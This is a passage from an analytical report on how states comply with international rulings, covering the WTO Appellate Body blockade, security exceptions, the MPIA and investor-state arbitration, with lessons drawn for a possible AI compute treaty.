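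Prior consent does not explain how far each government complied. China and Russia had both joined the law of the sea convention, but China refused outright and Russia paid half. Britain moved furthest, in response to an opinion it had never agreed to. Consent may still matter more narrowly. The United States and China never disputed that the WTO could hear the trade cases, whereas the governments that refused over Nicaragua, the South China Sea and Ukraine all denied that they had agreed to let judges decide that particular question. A precise dispute clause would at least make that defence less convincing.

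Domestic support for complying with a ruling helps only if the supporters have the power to carry it out. Bush wanted to comply with both rulings and had the authority to lift the steel tariffs himself, but he could not make Texas reopen a murder case.

The threat of retaliation worked over steel because the EU named the products and the date, and because the tariffs were worth less to Bush than what he stood to lose. Sanctions on Russia have been much larger and have not stopped the war. In an AI dispute, the United States and China are better placed to retaliate against each other than any other state is. After China restricted rare earths in 2025, the United States lifted limits it had just placed on sales of chip-design software to China, as part of a deal to restore supplies. The two countries can hurt each other in this way without a tribunal's permission.

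### Do great powers obey only when little is at stake?

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued just before the South China Sea award that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted a ruling it believed infringed its sovereignty or national security. The table mostly supports this. No government in it gave up a war, a weapon or a military position because a tribunal told it to.

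However, the words "in its own view" make the claim hard to disprove, because its defenders can always say that a government that complied had little at stake. The two rounds of steel tariffs show how much the stated justification matters. The United States accepted the ruling against tariffs meant to protect an industry but rejected the one against tariffs on the same product that it had justified by national security. Governments already talk about frontier AI as a matter of national security, so they would probably reject an adverse ruling on it too.

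*Avena* shows that a great power may disobey a ruling even in a minor case. The United States failed to review 51 convictions as required, although doing so would not have weakened it at all.

An older case looks more like an order to halt AI training than any of these. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over radioactive fallout from its nuclear tests in the Pacific, and in June the ICJ told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory. France did not appear in court and carried on testing that summer and the next. In January 1974 it ended its acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Later that year it announced it would move its tests underground, and the Court closed the case because the applicants had got what they asked for.

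France stopped atmospheric nuclear tests once it could continue its bomb programme without them. Britain signed a treaty giving up the Chagos Islands on terms that kept the military base. So a great power may accept even a substantial change if it keeps the capability it cares about. A state could keep its models under an order to submit them to outside tests or guard their weights, but not under an order to stop training them. The French example suggests that a government ordered to stop training would look for another way to get the same capability before it complied.

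### What a refused ruling can still change

Defenders of international courts reply that a ruling can improve the winner's bargaining position even if the loser rejects it. The best evidence is the Chagos opinion, which made British sovereignty harder to defend each year, and ministers eventually argued that a deal was the safest way to protect the base. The Dutch also recovered half of an award that Russia had refused to recognise.

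Philippine officials told Reuters that the 2016 award strengthened their legal position and helped deepen military cooperation with the United States, Japan and Australia. The ruling may have contributed less than they suggest. Jay Batongbacal, a law of the sea specialist at the University of the Philippines, credits China's own behaviour, without which he says the Philippines would not have gained so many partners. The award has not produced a settlement either. China and the Southeast Asian governments have provisionally agreed on about 80% of a code of conduct for the South China Sea, but not on whether it will be legally binding (Cepeda, *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive*, 2026).

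Nicaragua's experience is less encouraging. Its claim for reparations may have helped it in the 1991 aid negotiations, but a poor country gave up a judgment in its favour to improve relations with the United States, which had lost the case. Other states can also use a refusal to comply in their own bargaining, as Nebenzia did when he cited the Nicaragua case to excuse Russia 36 years after the judgment.

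In an AI dispute, a ruling would be most useful to a claimant that needed to persuade other governments to act. If a tribunal found that China had broken a compute limit, the United States could use that finding to ask the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing the chip-making machines they had sold to China. A ruling against the United States would be harder to use this way, because the countries that are its main suppliers also depend on the United States for their defence.

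## How the WTO's appeals system was built and then blocked

The governments that lost the steel and rare earths cases complied within months, partly because of the WTO's procedure. For almost 25 years, a government that lost a case could delay the next step in that procedure but not prevent it. That changed in December 2019, when the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeals tribunal, no longer had enough judges to hear a case. The United States had refused to let the other members replace judges whose terms had ended.

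### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's negotiators removed the veto that losing governments had under the GATT. Every member sits on the Dispute Settlement Body, which sets up panels, adopts their reports and authorises retaliation unless all members object. The winner would have to object too, so approval is practically automatic. In return, governments gained a right of appeal, because a badly reasoned panel report would otherwise have become binding.

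| Step | What happens | Time limit | Can the defending government block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The two governments try to settle | 60 days | It can refuse to settle, but the complainant can then request a panel |
| Panel | Usually three people examine the facts and the law | 9 months | Only once: a second request succeeds |
| Appeal | Three of the seven Appellate Body members review points of law | 90 days | Not until 2019 |
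| Adoption | The ruling becomes binding | 30 days after the appeal | No |
| Reasonable period | The loser changes its law or practice | Usually 15 months at most | No |
| Compliance panel | A panel decides whether the changes are enough | 90 days | No, though it can appeal |
| Retaliation | The winner withdraws trade benefits from the loser | 60 days for an arbitrator to set the amount | No, but it can dispute the amount |

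Brazil has only just started this process. It requested a panel on 24 November 2026 over new American duties of 25% and 12.5%, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, the United States cannot block the panel.

If each stage took the full time allowed, the losing side would have about 30 months from the complaint before it had to comply. Panels often take longer than allowed. China filed a complaint about President Trump's 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs within two weeks after they took effect, but waited 56 months for a ruling.

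The winner may retaliate only if the loser has not complied when the reasonable period ends. The rules are unclear on whether a compliance panel must first confirm the failure, so the two governments often sign an agreement on the order of these steps. The EU and Indonesia were discussing such an agreement in 2026, according to *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

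If the two sides disagree about the amount of retaliation, an arbitrator estimates how much the breach costs the winning side each year and normally caps retaliation at that figure. In 2019 an arbitrator let the United States retaliate against about $7.5 billion of European trade a year over subsidies to Airbus. A year later the EU got permission to retaliate against about $4 billion of American trade a year over subsidies to Boeing.

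Small states get much less from this rule. Antigua and Barbuda, which has about 100,000 people, won a case over American limits on online gambling and asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, but the arbitrator allowed $21 million. Antigua could retaliate by suspending its protection of American intellectual property, since higher tariffs would mostly have hurt Antiguans. It got final permission in 2013 and had still not used it a decade later.

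An arbitrator in an AI case would have no trade figures to work from. If a state let a developer exceed a compute limit, the other parties would lose some safety and perhaps some military or commercial advantage, and there is no accepted way to put a monetary value on either loss. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this problem by setting penalties in advance, such as a fixed cut in the violator's access to advanced chips.

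### Why a breach costs nothing at first

As the steel case showed, a government that loses a case owes nothing for past harm if it complies by the end of the reasonable period, and if it refuses, it faces retaliation only from then on. In 2000 a compliance panel did tell Australia to recover a subsidy it had already paid to a leather company, but many members criticised the ruling and later panels did not follow it. The WTO also has no provisional measures, so a panel cannot order a government to suspend a disputed policy while the case is pending.

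In the earlier example with invented numbers, a violator gained *b* a month and faced a penalty that continued after the ruling. Under WTO rules, it could avoid the penalty by complying on the last permitted day. With a discount factor of 0.98 and a deadline 30 months away, it would keep gains worth about 23*b* in today's terms.

Governments accept this partly because each expects to be a defendant sometimes, and because a trade breach usually does limited damage in two or three years. A frontier AI developer could train several generations of models in that time. The government could then comply by stopping further runs, while the developer kept the unlawfully trained models. To prevent this, an AI treaty would need interim orders and powers over existing models, such as the power to make the developer delete the weights.

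### How one member emptied the bench

The Dispute Settlement Body appoints Appellate Body judges by ordinary consensus, so a single government can block any candidate. The negotiators removed the veto from almost every other important step but kept it for appointments. Each judge served four years and could serve four more if no government objected.

The United States used this power before Trump took office. In May 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, citing rulings he had taken part in. The other six judges warned that tying reappointment to particular cases could damage trust in their independence.

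From 2017 the Trump administration blocked all appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Ujal Singh Bhatia, then its chair, said in a speech that two colleagues whose terms ended in 2017 and a third who resigned had not been replaced, although the rules require WTO members to fill vacancies "as they arise" (Bhatia 2018). Two more terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one judge, two short of the three needed to hear an appeal. The last judge's term ended a year later, and the Biden administration continued to block appointments.

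The United States is the most frequent defendant in WTO disputes. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) counts 327 complaints against the United States, the EU, China and Russia between 1995 and September 2025, 165 of them against the United States.

### The American objections and the replies

The Office of the US Trade Representative set out the US objections to the Appellate Body in a 174-page report in February 2020. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry, METI, summarises them. Some objections are procedural. The Appellate Body often missed its 90-day deadline for deciding appeals, and judges finished their cases after their terms had expired. The Appellate Body also expected panels to follow its earlier rulings, although no WTO agreement makes those rulings binding precedents.

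The more serious charge was that the judges had invented obligations. WTO rules forbid panels and the Appellate Body to add to or reduce the rights and duties that members negotiated. One American example was "zeroing", a way of calculating anti-dumping duties. An official compares an exporter's prices abroad with its prices at home and counts a sale as zero whenever the price abroad is higher. That sale then cannot offset sales made below the home price, which raises the duty. The United States maintained that the negotiators had not agreed to ban the method, and the anti-dumping agreement requires panels to accept a national authority's reading if it is one of several permissible ones. The Appellate Body nevertheless repeatedly ruled against zeroing.

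The other main example concerns Chinese state-owned companies. WTO limits on subsidies apply to money from a government or a "public body". The United States considered any company controlled by a government to be a public body. In 2011 the Appellate Body required evidence that the company exercised governmental authority, which made it harder to challenge subsidies from China's state-owned banks and steel mills.

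Many governments shared some of these concerns. In 2019, Australia, Chile and Japan proposed that members confirm two limits on the Appellate Body, that it hears appeals only on questions of law and that its rulings are not binding precedents. David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, combined such ideas in a draft decision that covered the deadline, expired terms, precedent and overreach. METI reports that a large majority of members supported it. The United States rejected it because members had not discussed why the judges had departed from the rules.

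Some critics take that refusal as a sign that the United States never wanted the system repaired. But the American answer is reasonable as far as it goes, since the 90-day limit was already in the rules and restating it would not have made the judges obey it. The charge of overreach is harder to settle, because governments often leave treaty wording vague when they cannot agree, and any ruling on that wording will disappoint someone. Robert Howse, in IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, finds that panels have continued to follow the Appellate Body's rulings since it stopped working. Panels may do this because they find its reasoning persuasive, or only because they prefer not to start again.

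The United States has not changed its position. In October 2026 it listed 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, and in November it again rejected the argument that the Appellate Body should operate while members negotiate reforms.

### Appeals into the void

A panel report that a party has appealed cannot become binding until the appeal is over. Because there are no judges to hear appeals, a government that loses before a panel can block the report indefinitely by appealing. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void", and it gives losing governments back the veto they had under the GATT.

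METI counted 26 such appeals by the end of March 2025, two of which later ended in agreement. The EU and Indonesia both appealed a ruling on stainless steel in November 2025, and the United States appealed one on clean-energy subsidies early in 2026, so the total is at least 28. The Appellate Body also left seven older appeals undecided when it stopped work. In June 2026, METI (2026) still listed two of Japan's cases, both against India, as at the Appellate Body.

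On 30 January 2026, a panel ruled for China against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act that rewarded companies for using American-made parts. The United States appealed, but at a meeting on 24 February it blocked, for the 95th time, the appointment of the judges needed to hear its appeal (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

The EU is one of the system's main defenders, so its appeal may be more revealing. It suggests that even a government that wants working courts may use a veto when one is available. The EU argued that the panel made serious legal errors and that Indonesia turned down repeated offers of arbitration, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026). Indonesia, which had itself appealed into the void after losing to the EU over nickel exports, complained that the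 EU had made no such offer.

Members complained less often after 2019. METI compares the five years up to 2019 with the five after it:

| | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New complaints | 105 | 38 |
| Disputes sent to a panel | 77 | 27 |
| Disputes with an adopted panel report | 44 | 13 |
| Disputes that ended by agreement, withdrawal or lapse | 11 | 20 |

The missing judges may not have caused all of the fall. Trump's first-term tariffs and the retaliation against them inflated the earlier figures, and governments had other concerns during the pandemic. New complaints then rose from 10 in 2024 to 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Six of the 2025 complaints concerned Trump's tariffs, according to the trade-law blog post *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026).

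A panel ruling that never becomes binding can still support a negotiation or justify retaliation. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate against a government that appeals a ruling to the blocked Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. Brazil passed a similar law in 2022 that lets it retaliate 60 days after giving notice. If Brazil won its new case and the United States appealed, Brazil could use that law, but the legality of doing so would be uncertain because WTO rules forbid members to retaliate without authorisation.

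### The reform talks

In 2022 governments promised to have a working dispute system by 2024. By the end of 2024 they had provisional drafts on some narrow points, such as restricting appeals to claims that affect what the loser must do. They still disagreed about whether the WTO should have a permanent appeals body and whether losers should have an automatic right to appeal. As of September 2026, Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) showed no reported progress since then.

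Ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 could not agree even on a plan for further talks about reforming the WTO. Brazil and Turkey blocked a longer extension of the ban on customs duties on digital transmissions, and the United States then refused to endorse the reform text, according to *WTO reform after Yaoundé* (Spisak, 2026). India had also opposed a substantive plan.

In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of Appellate Body judges for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. By 24 November it had done so 102 times, and 132 of the WTO's 166 members were sponsoring the proposal to fill the seats.

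### The substitute that willing members built

WTO rules allow two members to settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. In April 2020 the EU, China and other members used this provision to create the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promised to send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators instead of the empty Appellate Body.

The two governments in a dispute first sign an agreement for that case. A government that dislikes the panel's report can have the panel's work suspended before the report goes to the whole membership, which prevents an appeal into the void. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten then hear the appeal and aim to finish within 90 days. Their award is binding, and the winner can use the WTO's ordinary procedures for compliance and retaliation.

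After the Yaoundé conference, the arrangement had 61 members that together accounted for roughly 60% of world trade, according to Junio (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*. The EU and its 27 states make up 28 of them. China, Japan, Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom also belong. The United States has not joined. India, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Russia were not on METI's list for March 2025. In February 2026, the EU was still complaining that Indonesia had declined to join.

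Arbitrators have issued few awards. In July 2022 they decided a dispute between the EU and Turkey over medicines under a one-off agreement modelled on the MPIA. They issued the first award under the MPIA itself that December, after 76 days, in an EU case about Colombian duties on frozen fries. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled on a dispute between the EU and China over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad. They reversed parts of a panel report that had favoured China.

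The MPIA may have more effect by changing what a losing government expects. Japan challenged Chinese duties on stainless steel in 2021, joined the MPIA in March 2023 and won before the panel that June. China did not appeal, and in July 2024 it removed the duties on Japanese steel but kept them for the EU, Indonesia and South Korea. METI, Japan's trade ministry, credits the MPIA and the panel victory for the removal. The ministry has an interest in that conclusion, but China's different treatment of the other exporters supports it. The evidence is less clear for Australian barley and wine. China lifted those duties after Australia brought WTO cases, but relations between the two governments had also improved.

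A group of states can thus rebuild a blocked tribunal for themselves, and China, a great power, has agreed to join one. However, they cannot make the United States, which blocked the original, take part. A similar arrangement for AI could settle disputes between China, the EU and the United Kingdom, but it would leave out the United States, which has the leading frontier developers.

### Who decides what counts as security

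Even with judges in place, governments may argue that the tribunal cannot rule on some disputes. Article XXI of the GATT allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These circumstances include trade in arms, trade in other goods that supply a military establishment, and war or another emergency in international relations. The article also lets a member withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests.

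Members avoided a ruling on this clause for decades. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained to the GATT about American export controls, and the other members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. One delegate argued that "every country must be the judge in the last resort" of its own security. The United States still takes this view, reading the words "which it considers" as covering the whole clause, so that a panel can only note that a member has invoked it.

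A panel rejected that reading in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). From 2016 Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods travelling across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that the panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel examined the clause in stages:

- Whether an emergency exists is a question of fact for the panel. An emergency can be an armed conflict, a latent one, or heightened tension or crisis.
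- A member may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
- The member decides whether its action is necessary, provided that the action has some plausible connection with those interests.

Russia won, because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in an emergency since 2014 and the restrictions were plausibly connected with it. Neither side appealed. The panel had asserted its power to judge security claims, but Russia had nothing to lose by accepting a ruling in its favor.

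In 2020 another panel used the same test in Qatar's complaint against Saudi Arabia, which had cut off relations with Qatar. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could stop a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not that the rupture explained its failure to prosecute a channel that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes. This could matter for AI, where a government might cite national security to excuse its failure to prosecute or inspect a developer. Saudi Arabia appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case, and the two countries ended the dispute after they reconciled.

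On 9 December 2022, panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey about Trump's tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. The United States had defended the tariffs by arguing that excess production capacity worldwide threatened its own metal industries. The panels held that an emergency in international relations must be at least comparable to war in gravity, and that excess capacity did not qualify. Later that month, another panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. It accepted that the United States had serious concerns about the territory but found that relations had not broken down far enough to count as an emergency. The United States appealed these rulings to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals.

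The American position has a sensible argument behind it. Judges cannot easily assess secret intelligence, and a government that believes its survival is at stake will probably ignore them, which would damage the tribunal. But the steel tariffs show how broadly a government can define "security". They applied to allies such as Japan, and James Mattis, the defence secretary, had told the administration that the military needed only about 3% of American steel production.

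The disagreement is now part of the reform talks. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, reports that the United States wants to make the exception fully self-judging, so that each state alone would decide whether it applies. Naidu warns that this would give large countries' industrial policies a protection that most developing countries could not use.

### China's complaint about chip export controls

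The WTO already has a dispute closely connected to frontier AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. American officials said China could use these chips to train military AI systems and model weapons. China filed a complaint, DS615, on 12 December, three days after the steel rulings. The United States agreed to talk but said the WTO was not an appropriate place to discuss national security. As of 2025, China had not asked for a panel.

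China would have a fairly strong claim under the GATT's general ban on export restrictions. The outcome would depend on the security exception. American lawyers could cite tension over Taiwan under the emergency provision, but the steel panels compared such emergencies to war, which would make that argument difficult. They might do better with the provision on goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, which requires no emergency. China could answer that the controls also stop sales to ordinary cloud companies and universities. No panel has decided how much civilian trade a state may block to keep a technology from another country's armed forces.

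China had little reason to find out, because the United States could block any ruling against it by appealing to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear cases. Winning could also have been inconvenient for China, which later cited national security for its own controls on rare earths.

### Appointing and renewing judges at an AI tribunal

An AI treaty could avoid the Appellate Body's paralysis by letting a majority of members elect the judges. ICJ judges need only a majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, where the permanent members cannot veto a candidate. For arbitration, the treaty can name someone to appoint arbitrators if a party refuses to. When China refused to appoint an arbitrator in the South China Sea case, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed one for it, along with three others.

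Renewable terms let the United States punish a judge for past rulings, which a single long term would prevent. The European Court of Human Rights switched from renewable six-year terms to single nine-year terms in 2010. At the ICJ, judges stay in office until members have elected their successors, and they finish the cases they have begun. If the WTO's treaty had contained clear rules of this kind, the United States would have had one less objection and could not have left the appeals body without judges.

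The drafters could also limit the damage from failed appointments by making a first ruling binding unless an appeals bench begins work within, say, 30 days. In October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final.

Better rules might not have satisfied the United States. Comerma describes three explanations that academics have given for the crisis: overreach by the judges, failures in the WTO's governance, and the collapse of the political bargain behind the trading system. Majority voting would mainly address the governance failures. If the third explanation is right, the United States might have ignored the judges' rulings or left the WTO if it had been unable to block their appointments. By leaving, it would at least have lost the trade benefits of membership, whereas the blockade let it keep those benefits and avoid binding rulings.

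Governments negotiating an AI treaty would face the same difficulty. The United States or China might refuse to join without some control over who judges it. One compromise would let each great power reject a limited number of candidates but require it to accept someone from those who remain. Members would also need a way to overrule interpretations they disliked. At the WTO, a three-quarters majority can do this, but members have never used the power, so a government that objected to a ruling had little recourse except against the judges.

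### A security exception in an AI treaty

The wording of a security exception largely determines what judges can review. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ considered a trade treaty that allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The court held that it could decide for itself what was necessary, and contrasted the clause with the GATT's, which covers action a state takes "which it considers necessary". The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada keeps "it considers necessary" but omits the GATT's list of circumstances in which the exception applies, so a panel has almost nothing to examine.

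Copying the GATT clause into a compute treaty would be risky because a government that exceeded the limit could argue that its rivalry with another AI power was an emergency. Under the *Traffic in Transit* test, "heightened tension or crisis" might be enough, and the government could easily make a plausible case that frontier AI is linked to national defence. The steel panels' stricter test would probably exclude ordinary rivalry, but the United States never accepted it. A self-judging clause would excuse a breach whenever the government chose to invoke it.

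A security exception makes more sense in a trade treaty, where security is an occasional reason to depart from the rules, than in an AI treaty, where it would be the main reason for the rules. Governments would also be most tempted to exceed an AI treaty's limits when they felt threatened. The drafters could therefore allow no exception to the central limits and protect only sensitive information, for example by letting judges or inspectors examine it in private. They could also let a state withdraw after giving notice. The state would have to leave openly and give up the treaty's benefits, and its rivals could respond during the notice period.

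## Why states turned against investor-state arbitration

A foreign company that wins a case against a government under an investment treaty can ask courts around the world to seize that government's property. These rulings come closer than any others in international law to letting the winner collect by force. A government that wins at the WTO, for example, can raise its tariffs but cannot take the loser's property. Governments have signed about 3,000 treaties that protect foreign investors, most of them since 1990, and many governments now want to leave them.

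### How a company sues a state

In an investment treaty, each state promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. It usually also agrees in advance to arbitrate with any investor who complains, so the company does not need its own government's support. Lawyers call the procedure investor-state dispute settlement, or ISDS. A typical case has five steps:

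1. The company notifies the government of the dispute and waits, often for six months, while they try to settle.
2. Each side appoints one arbitrator. They agree on a third to preside, or an outside official chooses one.
3. The tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, whether the state broke the treaty and how much the breach cost the company.
4. If the company wins, the tribunal orders damages.
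5. If the state does not pay, the company takes the award to the courts of any country where the state has property.

Tribunals can rarely order a losing state to do anything except pay money, according to *Compliance politics and international investment disputes* (Strain, Lie and colleagues, 2024). The state can therefore keep the law that caused the dispute if it pays.

Most companies arbitrate at the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). Every member of the ICSID Convention must enforce the financial part of an award as if it were a final judgment of its own courts, as Howard Kennedy's *The UK Supreme Court clarifies state immunity in ICSID award enforcement* explains. National judges cannot re-examine the case, and only an ICSID committee can annul an award, on narrow grounds such as corruption or a failure to give reasons. Companies that arbitrate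 elsewhere rely on the 1958 New York Convention, which lets national courts refuse enforcement for a few reasons, including public policy.

Getting a court to recognise an award is easier than collecting the money. International law protects a foreign state's embassies, warships and usually its central bank reserves from seizure, so creditors must find property the state uses commercially. A state that joins ICSID gives up its immunity from proceedings to recognise an award, but not its property's immunity from seizure. Australia's highest court drew this distinction in 2023, according to HFW's *Blasket Renewable Investments LLC v Kingdom of Spain [2025] FCA 1028*.

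### How often states pay

The first large study of whether states pay investor-state awards, by Emmanuel Gaillard and Ilija Mitrev Penusliski in 2020, examined 170 awards against the 32 most frequently sued states. *Compliance with ISDS Awards* (Chernykh, Langford and colleagues, 2022) reports that the study found states had paid 85. Annulment proceedings were pending in another 34 cases, and nobody could establish what had happened in the other 51. The confirmed payment rate is 63% if the pending cases are left out, whereas lawyers had assumed for decades that states nearly always paid. Chernykh and colleagues add that states rarely paid until they had challenged the award or the investor had gone to court.

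ICSID's own study is more positive. States paid voluntarily or settled in 66% of the 151 damages cases with awards issued by the end of 2021, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The rate rises to 90% if awards that investors were still trying to enforce are excluded. But the excluded awards are mostly ones that a state has refused to pay, so the 66% figure is more informative. A settlement may also be for much less than the tribunal ordered.

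These rates are no higher than several of the estimates for final ICJ judgments, even though creditors can seize assets to enforce investment awards. The comparison is a little unfair to investment tribunals, because every damages award requires the loser to pay money, often a large sum. The average award in the ten years to 2021 was about $218 million, excluding three awards totalling $50 billion against Russia over the oil company Yukos.

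Argentina's record also suggests that asset seizure may matter less than other pressure. Argentina resisted paying five awards issued from 2005 to 2008, then settled them in 2013, mostly with bonds and at a discount. Daniel Peat, whose study Chernykh and colleagues summarise, found that the threat of enforcement in court played a minimal part. Argentina wanted development bank loans and access to bond markets, and the United States had suspended Argentina's trade preferences.

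### Spain's unpaid renewable energy awards

In 2007 Spain guaranteed generous prices for electricity from wind and solar plants. After the financial crisis it cut this support, including for plants already built. About fifty investors brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects energy investments, and many won. By June 2026 Spain owed 27 of them €1.75 billion in compensation. With interest and legal costs the total was about €2.29 billion, and Spain had paid "virtually none of it", according to Staunton in *European Business Magazine*.

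EU law gave Spain a reason not to pay. Achmea, a Dutch insurer, had won €22 million from Slovakia over a law that stopped health insurers from distributing their profits. In March 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the arbitration clause in the treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia was incompatible with EU law. As Jenner & Block's *European Commission Decision at Odds with International Arbitration Practice* explains, the Court reasoned that governments must leave questions of EU law to EU courts, not outside arbitrators. In 2021 the Court applied the same reasoning to claims by EU investors against EU states under the Energy Charter Treaty.

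The European Commission then treated the awards as subsidies that needed its approval. In March 2025 it found that a €101 million award to the investor Antin was illegal state aid. It told Spain not to pay and to make sure nobody collected the money by other means (EU Law Live's *Commission finds that arbitration award ordering Spain to pay compensation*). Spain now cannot comply with both the ICSID Convention, which requires it to pay Antin, and EU law, which forbids the payment.

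Courts outside the EU have mostly sided with the investors. The UK Supreme Court ruled against Spain in March 2026. In June the US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal, which left in place a ruling that Spain's objection to the arbitration clause did not justify dismissing the cases at the outset (Troutman Pepper Locke's *After Twin Cert Denials, D.C. Courts Cement Path for Enforcing Arbitral Awards* (2026)). By early October American judges had issued four more judgments against Spain, for a total of thirteen (El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026)). Later that month a Singapore court rejected Spain's appeal over an award of €291 million (El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026)).

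The creditors have meanwhile looked for Spanish assets to seize, and by August 2026 they had identified 400 (Morcillo, 2026, *Los acreedores de España por las renovables se preparan para cobrar*). During the football World Cup in the United States that summer, they targeted companies with financial ties to the Spanish team (Micheletti, 2026, *Spain dismisses threat World Cup team’s assets could be seized*). They also went after the fees that Eurocontrol, an air traffic organisation in Brussels, collects for Spain's state-owned air navigation company, Enaire. Belgian courts at first ordered the seizure of €482 million of these payments in one case (The Corner, *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire*). But in October 2026 a Belgian court lifted a separate €75 million seizure (Ponce de León, 2026, *La justicia belga da la razón a España por el impago*) after finding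 that enforcing the awards was illegal (Europa Press, 2026, *Justicia belga anula embargo de Blasket contra España*).

The pursuit has produced some money. In June 2025 Spain paid €32 million to Blasket, an American fund that buys awards from the original winners. Blasket's lawyers, Gibson Dunn (2025), say this was the first time Spain had paid a court judgment enforcing one of the awards, and they credit a worldwide search for Spanish assets. Even a payment may not end a dispute. In August 2026 the European Commission announced an inquiry into an award on which Spain had paid Blasket, although the original winner, JGC, is a Japanese company (*Commission opens in-depth State aid investigation into arbitration award*).

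Spain's legal excuse is unusual, since few states belong to an organisation that forbids them to pay. But the case shows how long a wealthy government with a legal excuse can avoid paying. In a June 2026 brief in *Kingdom of Spain v. Blasket Renewable Investments LLC* (2026), two of the investors pointed out that seven years had passed since their awards.

### Who left, and why

| State | What prompted the change | What the government did |
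|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | A claim by a water company after protests in Cochabamba, and plans to nationalise industries | Left ICSID in 2007 |
| Ecuador | Oil companies' claims over a cancelled contract and a windfall tax | Left ICSID in 2010, rejoined in 2021 |
| Venezuela | A wave of claims after it nationalised oil projects and other businesses | Left ICSID in 2012 |
| South Africa | A 2007 claim against mining rules meant to increase Black ownership | Began to end its treaties in 2012 and sent investors to its own courts |
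| India | A 2011 award over slow courts, then claims over taxes | Gave notice to end 58 treaties from 2016 |
| Indonesia | A claim of more than $1 billion over coal licences | Announced in 2014 that it would end more than 60 treaties |

States that withdrew rarely escaped arbitration quickly. A state that leaves ICSID is still bound by its investment treaties, many of which let companies arbitrate elsewhere. If it withdraws from those treaties too, their survival clauses typically protect existing investments for another ten to twenty years.

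Wealthy countries turned against the system later, after companies began to sue them too. In 2011 Australia required cigarette makers to use plain packets. Philip Morris had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary a few months earlier, and it sued under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights, because the company had restructured when it could already foresee the dispute. The tribunal did not consider whether the packaging law broke the treaty. Australia spent about A$24 million on the case and recovered roughly half.

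In Europe, the *Achmea* ruling led 23 EU governments to sign an agreement in 2020 that ended about 130 investment treaties among themselves. Many of them then turned against the Energy Charter Treaty over climate policy. In 2021 the German company RWE claimed about €1.4 billion from the Netherlands over a law that would end coal power by 2030, though it later dropped the case. France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the EU itself all left the treaty between 2023 and 2025, but its survival clause protects existing investments for twenty years after a member leaves.

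States have retreated from investor-state arbitration but have not abandoned it. They have terminated 592 investment agreements, according to UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development agency. They concluded 44 new ones in 2025, 62% of which contained traditional investment protection, according to UNCTAD (2026). Yearly filings have stayed below 2015–2021 levels since 2022, but companies still brought at least 56 known cases in 2025, bringing the total to 1,463, according to UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026). Investors sought $100 million or more in about 60% of cases, and more than $1 billion in 143, according to UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025).

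Governments have also tried to repair the system, and since 2017 they have discussed reforms in a working group of UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law. The EU wants a standing court with salaried judges and an appeals level, where the parties would no longer choose their arbitrators. The group has produced a code of conduct for arbitrators and a plan for a centre to advise poorer states, but it has not produced a court after nine years of talks. Chernykh and colleagues add that it is legally uncertain whether national courts could enforce such a court's decisions under the New York Convention. If the drafters of an AI treaty wanted a permanent tribunal with similar powers, they would have to write the duty to enforce its decisions into the treaty.

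### The case for keeping it

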